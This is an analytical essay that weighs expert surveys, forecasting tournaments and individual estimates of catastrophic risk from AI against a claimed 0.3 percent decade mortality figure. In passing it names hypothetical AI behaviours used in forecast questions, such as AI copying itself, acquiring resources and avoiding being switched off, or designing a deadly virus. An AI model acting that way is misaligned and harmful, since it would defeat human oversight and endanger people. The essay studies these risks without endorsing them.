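Of the people Grace's team contacted, 15 percent responded in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. A common concern is that worried researchers were more willing to take part. AI Impacts accepts that specialists in AI safety are probably over-represented, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent. This is the most convincing reply to the concern, because people who had thought little about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm.

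Researchers who find the subject silly might also have stayed away, which would raise the estimates. The vague invitation makes this less likely, because most people would not have known that extinction would come up. About 15 percent of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. In 2024 the team asked people who declined why they had done so. Only twelve replied, and two of them said they expected such research to have unwelcome consequences, such as support for slowing AI down.

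Women responded to the survey at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population surveyed. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their underrepresentation would raise the survey's estimates of those risks.

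None of this measures the opinions of people who never opened the email, and the median is quite sensitive to them. On the question about the long run, 42 percent of respondents gave a probability below 5 percent. If about 51 percent of non-respondents would have done so, a modest difference, the median for everyone contacted would drop below 5 percent. The claim about "many experts" is much safer. Even if every non-respondent thought the risk was zero, more than 1,500 published AI researchers would still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. A claim about "most experts" would need stronger evidence.

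Critics have also questioned the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which give grants for work on AI safety. AI Impacts answers that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so its staff have little reason to please its funders, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce the bias that critics fear. The team has also kept nearly all of the questions the same since 2016, which gives some protection against bias.

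Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. This is probably the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that AI Impacts compares with its own, and which had a response rate of 4 percent. Its finding need not contradict the results above, since, as Portfolio notes, someone can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about other problems from day to day. Similarly, when asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 83 percent of the 2024 respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for false information such as deepfakes, but only 43 to 46 percent did for powerful AI with badly set goals.

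Still, it is a little strange to believe in a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similar and worry more about deepfakes. Some respondents may expect the catastrophe only after the thirty years, or put most of the 10 percent on disempowerment. Others may not take their own number very seriously. Their views on the pace of AI development raise the same doubt. In 2024, 34 percent said faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34 percent said slower progress would. This split is consistent with a belief in large risks if respondents also expect large benefits, but one would hardly predict it from the median alone.

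People who work on the problem full-time are at the other extreme. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, leaders and researchers in the AI safety and existential-risk communities answered a questionnaire. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. These estimates cover any cause, though AI is presumably the main one. If the risk were constant over time, 25 percent by 2100 would be nearly 4 percent a decade. But the respondents' median date for a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was 2033, so many of them probably think the risk over the next ten years is higher than that.

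These respondents have thought about the risk longer than most people, but few of them would have chosen this work, or been invited to the summit, if they considered the risk negligible. Their median shows how seriously the AI safety community takes the danger, but it doesn't represent the opinion of AI researchers in general. The median among AI researchers in 2024 was 10 percent, less than half as high, even though their estimate had no time limit.

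### Statements by individuals

People in the field often use p(doom) to mean their personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Many of these estimates have no time limit, but in September 2026 a few of the most prominent people in the field gave estimates for the next decade, the same period Jones uses. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI in that period at more than 10 percent. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

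Both figures are for extinction, so they avoid the survey's conversion problems, and both are far above 0.3 percent. Assuming a constant hazard can greatly distort a person's view. A 10 percent risk in every decade would add up to 65 percent over a century, but someone who gives 10 percent for the next ten years may well expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superhuman AI and to fall afterwards.

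Journalists can easily confuse the periods that estimates cover. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Anthropic researchers' estimate as a risk of more than 10 percent "this decade", but Hubinger's estimate in the article itself is for "the next decade". Counting from 2026, "this decade" ends in three or four years and "the next decade" in ten.

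Other statements are even harder to compare. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half but gives no date. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 percent, which he considers absurdly high. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" but doesn't attach a number to it.

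Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Public statements in general are also unrepresentative, because researchers who think the risk is one in a million have little reason to announce it and newspapers have little reason to report it.

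Some experts publicly dispute the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, but usually without giving a probability of their own. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains that nobody can prove or disprove such predictions. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one of the usual scenarios, in which an AI creates a virus that kills everyone. He argues that designing the virus would not be enough, because every step of making it has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions, and a single mistake can ruin the process. This is a reason to lower the probability of that scenario, though by an unspecified amount, and it doesn't address other routes such as cyberattacks.

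The highest of the recent dated figures is conditional. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Few other estimates are nearly as high, but a conditional estimate of this kind is closer than the survey answers to the starting point of Jones's model, which is the risk without any spending. The survey questions do not ask respondents to ignore efforts to reduce the risk. Someone who answers 5 percent may believe that the risk would be 15 percent if companies and governments did nothing, and that their efforts will prevent two thirds of it. Using that 5 percent as the starting point would understate the value of the spending.

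## Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 and 2050

Other forecasters have answered questions about 2030 and 2050, unlike the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed. The first version of Jones's claim covers the decade from early 2025 to early 2035, so testing it against these forecasts still takes some interpolation, but over a few years instead of most of a century.

### The tournament of 2022

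The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity, about 30 of whom specialized in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their numbers.

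It is hard to reward forecasters for accuracy about 2100 because most of them will have died by then. For dates after 2030, the institute instead used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those whose predictions came closest earned the highest scores. The institute also offered prizes for well-argued reasons. Skill at predicting peers' answers is a good substitute for accuracy only if those peers tend to be right.

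The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities that AI will cause one or the other:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35 percent | 5 percent | 12 percent |
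| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01 percent | 0.73 percent | 2.13 percent |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02 percent | 1.1 percent | 3 percent |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001 percent | 0.03 percent | 0.38 percent |

A constant hazard fits these answers badly over short periods. If the experts' 12 percent were spread evenly over the 78 years from the end of 2022 to the end of 2100, the risk by the end of 2030 would be

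1 − (1 − 0.12)^(8/78) ≈ 1.3 percent

The experts put the risk by 2030 at 0.35 percent, about a quarter of what the formula gives for them. The superforecasters' figure is about a twentieth of what it gives for them. For 2050, however, the formula gives 4.5 percent for the experts and 0.77 percent for the superforecasters, close to their answers of 5 and 0.73 percent. Both groups apparently expected little danger before 2030 and a rapid increase afterwards, so the risk by 2035 depends on how soon the increase begins.

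The experts' forecasts imply a 1.5 percent risk of catastrophe by 2035 if the probability rises in a straight line between 2030 and 2050, and a 0.7 percent risk if it grows by the same percentage every year. The superforecasters' forecasts imply risks of 0.19 and 0.03 percent, respectively.

The two groups disagree most about the near future. Their median forecasts for a catastrophe differ by a factor of 35 for 2030 but less than 6 for 2100, and for extinction the factors are 200 and 8. In their written reasons, the teams argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any way to kill so many people. Sceptics thought this would be extremely difficult logistically, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would have little reason to devote resources to killing them, and humans would defend themselves. Others listed engineered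 diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. Remoteness is a better argument against extinction than against the death of one person in ten, which may be why the superforecasters considered a catastrophe by 2050 about 24 times as likely as extinction, while for the experts the ratio was less than five.

Timing explains only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2 to 6 percent among the experts. The gap shrank from a factor of nine to six, so most of it must come from different views of what such an AI would do.

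The experts' medians warrant caution, partly because they come from about 30 people. Readers who discussed the announcement pointed out that 51 percent of all the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. They also quoted the full report, in which about 42 percent of the experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the experts who stayed may have been more worried than AI specialists in general.

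The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth (only five people) put the chance of catastrophe at 0.03 percent by 2030 and 0.5 percent by 2050, roughly a tenth of the medians for the whole group. The superforecasters scored better than the experts overall, but Hadshar notes that their advantage came from predicting one another's answers. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their higher scores may not reflect greater accuracy.

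The superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a low probability and considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Yet when participants divided an additional 10,000 dollars among efforts to avoid existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters may have thought AI risk was underfunded.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

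The tournament's forecasts date from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year series of surveys. The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, included a catastrophe question with the same threshold as the tournament's.

This time, experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. If progress is slow, the median expert sees a 0.08 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk,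 which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

The 5 percent by 2050 in the rapid scenario matches the AI experts' median in the tournament, where participants made no assumption about the speed of progress. The experts of 2026 don't seem more worried about 2050 than those of 2022, despite four years of very fast progress, but they are a different group of people, so this is weak evidence of a trend. In their written reasons, the panellists disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead to protective rules.

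The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives neither an overall probability nor the superforecasters' medians for this question. However, the experts' overall probability can be bounded from their estimates for slow and rapid progress. LEAP also has a scenario for moderate progress. If each expert's risk estimate for moderate progress lies between their estimates for slow and rapid progress, then so does their overall probability, however they weight the scenarios. The median overall probability must then lie between the two published medians, which are 0.08 and 1 percent for 2030, and 1 and 5 percent for 2050.

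Individual answers vary much more than this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts, across all the questions analysed, to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

Wave 9 also included a question about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damages. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts on this question, which suggests that their low figures in the tournament reflect doubt that AI could kill hundreds of millions of people rather than a general belief that AI is safe.

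Wave 10, which the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in June and July 2026, did not update any of these figures. It was about the benefits of AI, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

### Why the scenarios cannot simply be weighted

In principle, it is easy to combine the scenarios into one number. The overall risk is the sum, over all scenarios, of

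probability of the scenario × risk of catastrophe in that scenario

For a while, LEAP seemed to have supplied the first factor: in November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to rapid progress by 2030. If we use this as a weight and treat everything else as slow progress for simplicity, the overall risk of a catastrophe by 2030 is 0.23 × 1 percent + 0.77 × 0.08 percent, or 0.29 percent. This happens to be almost the same as Jones's 0.3 percent, although it is the probability of an event, not a mortality rate.

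But the panellists had forecast how the panel would vote, not the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the question, which was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why an expert's forecast of the panel's vote can differ from the probability she gives to rapid progress. In a version of titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20 percent to choose it if progress is slower. Her best forecast of the vote for "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77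 × 20, or 36 percent. With the same expectations about the panel, an expert who forecasts a 23 percent vote for "rapid" may believe that the chance of rapid progress is only about 4 percent. Giving rapid progress a 4 percent weight lowers the overall risk by 2030 from 0.29 to 0.12 percent.

It isn't clear which question the panellists had in mind. At least one, a superforecaster, later said he had misread it, and titotal thinks many others probably did too, because the scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages and nothing at the end reminded readers what to estimate. The institute had worded the question so that it could score the forecasts in 2030 even if people disagreed about how fast progress had been. It has corrected its report, which now gives the 23 percent as a share of panellists. It maintains that the error does not affect the report's main findings, which may well be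 true but doesn't help someone who needs a weight for the rapid scenario.

A separate problem, according to a commenter on titotal's post, is that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030. People who expect less than that have to choose "slow" as the closest match, and the 0.08 percent may be too high for the world they expect. The description may also have influenced their expectations.

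Even correct average weights would not be enough, because experts who expect rapid progress may also think it more dangerous. Suppose one expert sees a 50 percent chance of rapid progress and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it happens, while another gives 2 percent and 0.2 percent. Ignoring the slower scenarios, their overall risks are 5 percent and 0.004 percent, an average of 2.5 percent. Multiplying their average weight (26 percent) by their average risk (5.1 percent) gives only 1.3 percent. The overall risk therefore has to be calculated for each person before averaging. In the eighth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists gave timelines for the rapid scenario. Those answers would be a better basis for weights if someone matched them with the same people's risk forecasts.

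### The Delphi study's mixed threshold

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gives much higher figures for 2030. Its panellists came from 37 countries and worked in universities, industry, government and civil society, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). For each AI risk, they divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for a business-as-usual future, in which nobody adds new safeguards, and for one with pragmatic mitigations.

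Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of a catastrophic outcome exceeded 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4 percent). With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent. IDM writes that under many risk-governance frameworks, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years is intolerable. Saeri and colleagues use 10 percent only as a reference level for comparing the risks, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it.

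These percentages can't be converted into death rates because the threshold mixes deaths with financial and intangible harm. For example, Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* reports that, even with mitigations, the experts gave a 12 percent chance of catastrophic environmental harm and an 11 percent chance of catastrophic inequality and unemployment. In both cases they were probably thinking mainly of financial loss or lasting damage to society rather than a million deaths by 2030, but the study doesn't separate the harms.

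We also can't add up the 24 risks, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and under weapons and cyberattacks. If 18 of the risks were instead independent and each had a 10 percent chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent.

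In the Wave 9 forecasts for the smaller harm event, experts thought that the event, if it happens at all, was equally likely to come before or after 2035, and they gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Their overall chance by 2031 is about 16 percent if the second figure is also conditional on the event happening, and 25 percent if it is not. The Delphi experts gave 21.5 percent to a single category of risk by late 2030, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. The inclusion of intangible harms is probably a large part of why the Delphi figure is so high despite that threshold. The use of means instead of medians might also contribute, and the panels may also disagree about the risk. A reader who took the Delphi percentages for chances of mass death would greatly overstate what other experts believe.

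### Estimates for a full decade

In 2024, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who have done well in public competitions, published estimates of the chance that various calamities would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. The estimates cover almost exactly the same period as Jones's claim.

Six forecasters gave figures for AI of 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 percent. They combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which means converting each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying the six odds together, taking the sixth root of the product, and converting it back to a probability. The result is 9.7 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 17.3 percent, so the choice of method nearly halves the group's estimate. One forecaster admitted wavering between 0.2 and 20 percent.

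One forecaster explained the arithmetic behind their estimate in the comments. They gave artificial superintelligence a 40 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70 percent if it arrived and 20 percent if it did not. The overall chance is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40 percent. A reader who thinks superintelligence has only a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2034, but accepts the other two figures, would still get 22.5 percent. Most of that comes from the 20 percent chance of a million deaths without superintelligence, which the forecaster thought could result from misuse or wars fought with AI, for example.

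Samotsvety allowed an event to count under several headings. If someone used a biological weapon invented by AI in a third world war, it would count under AI, biological weapons and war, so the group's 9.7 percent for AI partly overlaps with its 23 percent for war. Some Wave 9 panellists also saw AI as so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. If the median expert in the rapid scenario attributes two thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI, some of that risk may come from wars and pandemics that AI makes worse. Research on keeping AI under human control might prevent few of the resulting deaths, which matters when basing a safety budget on the total.

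Samotsvety's 9.7 percent would amount to an expected mortality of 0.3 percent only if the average event killed about 3 percent of the world's population, or roughly 250 million people. The group did not estimate how far deaths would exceed its threshold of one million. The low threshold also makes it hard to say how much Samotsvety disagrees with the tournament's superforecasters. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* found the criteria for the two groups' earlier forecasts hard to reconcile, but thought the gap between the forecasts was too large to come from the definitions alone. They guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer thinking about AI and knew more about the technology.

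The newest estimates come from AI systems. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems forecast various disasters. They estimate the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Both limits are compatible with most of the human forecasts above, but the systems have probably learned from text that includes such forecasts, so their agreement should count for little as independent evidence.

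### The forecasts as expected mortality

The table below gives all mortality figures as percentages of the world's population. The lower figure for expected mortality applies if every event kills only as many people as its threshold requires, and the higher figure applies if every event kills everyone. For the tournament, the lower figure also uses the separate forecasts of extinction, counting extinction as the death of everyone and every other catastrophe as the death of exactly one person in ten. This is approximate because it involves subtracting one median from another. The ranges for 2035 cover both straight-line and constant percentage growth in the probability between 2030 and 2050.

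| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 | Does it reach 0.3 percent by 2035? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI experts | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.12 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 5 | Yes with straight-line growth; otherwise only if the average catastrophe kills at least 44 percent of people |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.73 | No |
| Wave 9 experts, slow progress | 0.008 to 0.08 | 0.015 to 0.31 | 0.1 to 1 | Only with straight-line growth and if nearly everyone dies |
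| Wave 9 experts, rapid progress | 0.1 to 1 | 0.15 to 2 | 0.5 to 5 | Yes, if the average catastrophe kills at least 15 to 20 percent of people |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | 0 to 21.5 | No forecast | No forecast | Impossible to tell |
| Samotsvety | No forecast | 0.001 to 9.7 (by 2034) | No forecast | Yes, if the average event kills at least 3 percent of people |
| AI forecasters, as reported by Harford | Below 0.5 | No forecast | Below 5 | Impossible to tell |

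The condition for the rapid scenario is not very demanding. The tournament AI experts' extinction figures imply that an average AI catastrophe would kill at least 15 percent of humanity if it came by 2030, and at least 30 percent if it came by 2050. If the Wave 9 experts had similar events in mind, their forecasts imply an expected mortality of at least 0.2 to 0.6 percent by 2035 under rapid progress. Someone who expects rapid progress and trusts these experts can therefore reasonably accept Jones's original claim, but someone who expects slow progress would have to assume a much higher death toll from a catastrophe to accept it.

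The claim mostly fails for the period through 2030. Forecasts by the tournament's AI experts reach 0.3 percent only if nearly every catastrophe kills almost everyone, and those by the Wave 9 experts reach it only if AI progress is rapid and the average catastrophe kills 30 percent of people. The ten-year claim therefore depends heavily on the years from 2031 to 2035, and none of these studies published a separate forecast of mass death for those years.

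The answer also depends on which pandemic benchmark is used. If it is the 0.08 percent expected from another Covid-scale pandemic in the coming decade, the estimates from the tournament's AI experts and the rapid scenario exceed it by 2035 even at the low end of their ranges. The superforecasters' estimates exceed it only near the top of their range. If the benchmark is instead the 0.44 to 0.81 percent of Americans who might have died without precautions, even the AI experts' estimates with straight-line growth fall slightly short at the low end, at 0.41 percent.

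Jones's published version, "over the next decade or two", is much easier to defend. Extending the same calculation to 2045 gives 0.6 to 3.8 percent for the tournament's AI experts and 0.33 to 4 percent for the rapid scenario, so both exceed 0.3 percent whatever death toll is assumed. The range is 0.05 to 0.77 percent for the slow scenario and 0.03 to 0.55 percent for the superforecasters. Even over two decades, the superforecasters' median supports the claim only if a typical AI catastrophe would kill more than half of humanity.

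## What forecasters' track records show

The tournament's AI experts considered an AI catastrophe by 2030 about 35 times as likely as its superforecasters did. One way to choose between the two groups is to check which has been more accurate in the past. By mid-2025, the answers were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, which covered subjects such as nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with participants' 2022 predictions.

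### Accuracy on the 38 questions

The institute compared the participants' accuracy with that of educated members of the public and two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and this difference could well be due to chance. Members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

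However, individual participants failed to beat either algorithm. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports a similar result from earlier research by Philip Tetlock, who found that political experts forecasting one to five years ahead had trouble beating simple extrapolation from how often such events had happened. They also struggled to outperform specialists from other fields.

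The algorithms' success is little evidence of how well they forecast rare events. A forecast of no change assigns zero probability to anything that has never happened, and it gets a perfect score every year until the event occurs. Someone who correctly gives an event a 2 percent chance will score worse than a forecast of zero 98 times out of 100. The participants may therefore have given sensible probabilities to the unlikely events and still scored worse than the algorithms.

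Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average forecaster to the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. A median cancels out errors in opposite directions but can't correct an error that most participants share, and most of them erred in the same direction on AI progress.

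### Forecasts of AI progress

Three of the resolved questions were about how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

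| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. All four outcomes happened because AI systems improved faster than most people expected. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios between the groups' probabilities would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

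The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 4.50 dollars and the median expert 3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology, although the errors in the two fields may have come from different experts.

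A more recent check comes from the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants made predictions about the 80 percent time horizon, a measure by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes 80 percent of the time. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. As the Forecasting Research Institute notes, this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, with more than seven months of the year left.

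The question does not resolve until the end of the year, so only forecasts below 3.1 hours have been proved wrong so far. Still, more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months came within three weeks. The same panel's median forecasts for when the horizon would reach eight hours were 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the May result. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, the reverse of 2022, so the groups' earlier errors are a poor guide to which of them is too cautious now.

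### Accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. If the most accurate participants had agreed that the risk from AI was high, or that it was low, that would have been a reason to prefer their view. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-term accuracy therefore doesn't justify preferring either the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' high ones, even though the experts made better guesses about AI progress.

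This doesn't show that skill and beliefs about risk are unrelated. A score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of a person's skill, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. Most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would make the measure of skill more precise and more relevant. But it also describes extending track records to long-term questions as an unsolved problem.

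Of the results from resolved questions, the underestimates of AI progress are the most likely to bear on the risk of catastrophe. As with the panel's scenarios, the overall risk is roughly the chance that sufficiently capable AI exists by a given date times the risk of catastrophe by then if it does. Someone who underestimated the pace of AI progress probably set the first factor too low, but how much this matters depends on how high that factor already was. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass humans in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned participants gave 88 percent, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director. Raising the sceptics' 90 percent to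 100 would increase their estimate of the risk this century by only a ninth. The two camps disagree almost entirely about the second factor, which benchmark scores don't measure.

Over ten years, the first factor matters much more. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 saw a 5 percent chance of such AI by 2035 and a 0.4 percent risk of extinction by then if it existed, for an overall risk of 0.02 percent. If rapid progress since then has convinced her that the chance of such AI is 50 percent, her overall estimate rises tenfold to 0.2 percent, even though she thinks AI is no more dangerous than before. That is still below Jones's 0.3 percent. So a forecaster's mistakes about AI progress can make her estimate for the coming decade much too low while barely affecting her estimate for the century.

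Faster progress could also affect the second factor in either direction, because it leaves governments and companies less time to prepare but might produce systems that help with defence. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration seem to have expected a long delay between powerful AI and serious harm. They gave a 30 percent chance that, within the next 1,000 years, AI would cause extinction or a similarly terrible outcome, such as the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The concerned participants gave 40 percent. Karger takes this to mean that much of the dispute is about when AI will become dangerous. Forecasters cannot tell from an olympiad medal how long the delay between powerful AI and serious harm will be.

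Evidence about dangerous behaviour might be more informative. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate for this century from about 0.1 to 1 percent if an independent body such as METR concluded that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at only about 1 percent. Given such probabilities, learning the answer to the project's best short-term question would be expected to narrow the initial 25-point gap between the camps by only about one percentage point.

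A test also can't distinguish between two groups that expect the same result. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters said how various results would change their forecasts of a threefold acceleration in AI development. Better-than-human performance on day-long research tasks would barely change their forecasts, since many already expected it by 2027. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the experts' median would rise to 20.5 percent and the superforecasters' to 18 percent.

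The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, so it would probably still be hard to tell which group is more accurate.

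### How to detect inflated small probabilities

Even a long track record might not reveal that a forecaster habitually exaggerates small risks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in their AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, using a thought experiment about scoring rules, the formulas that score forecasts against outcomes.

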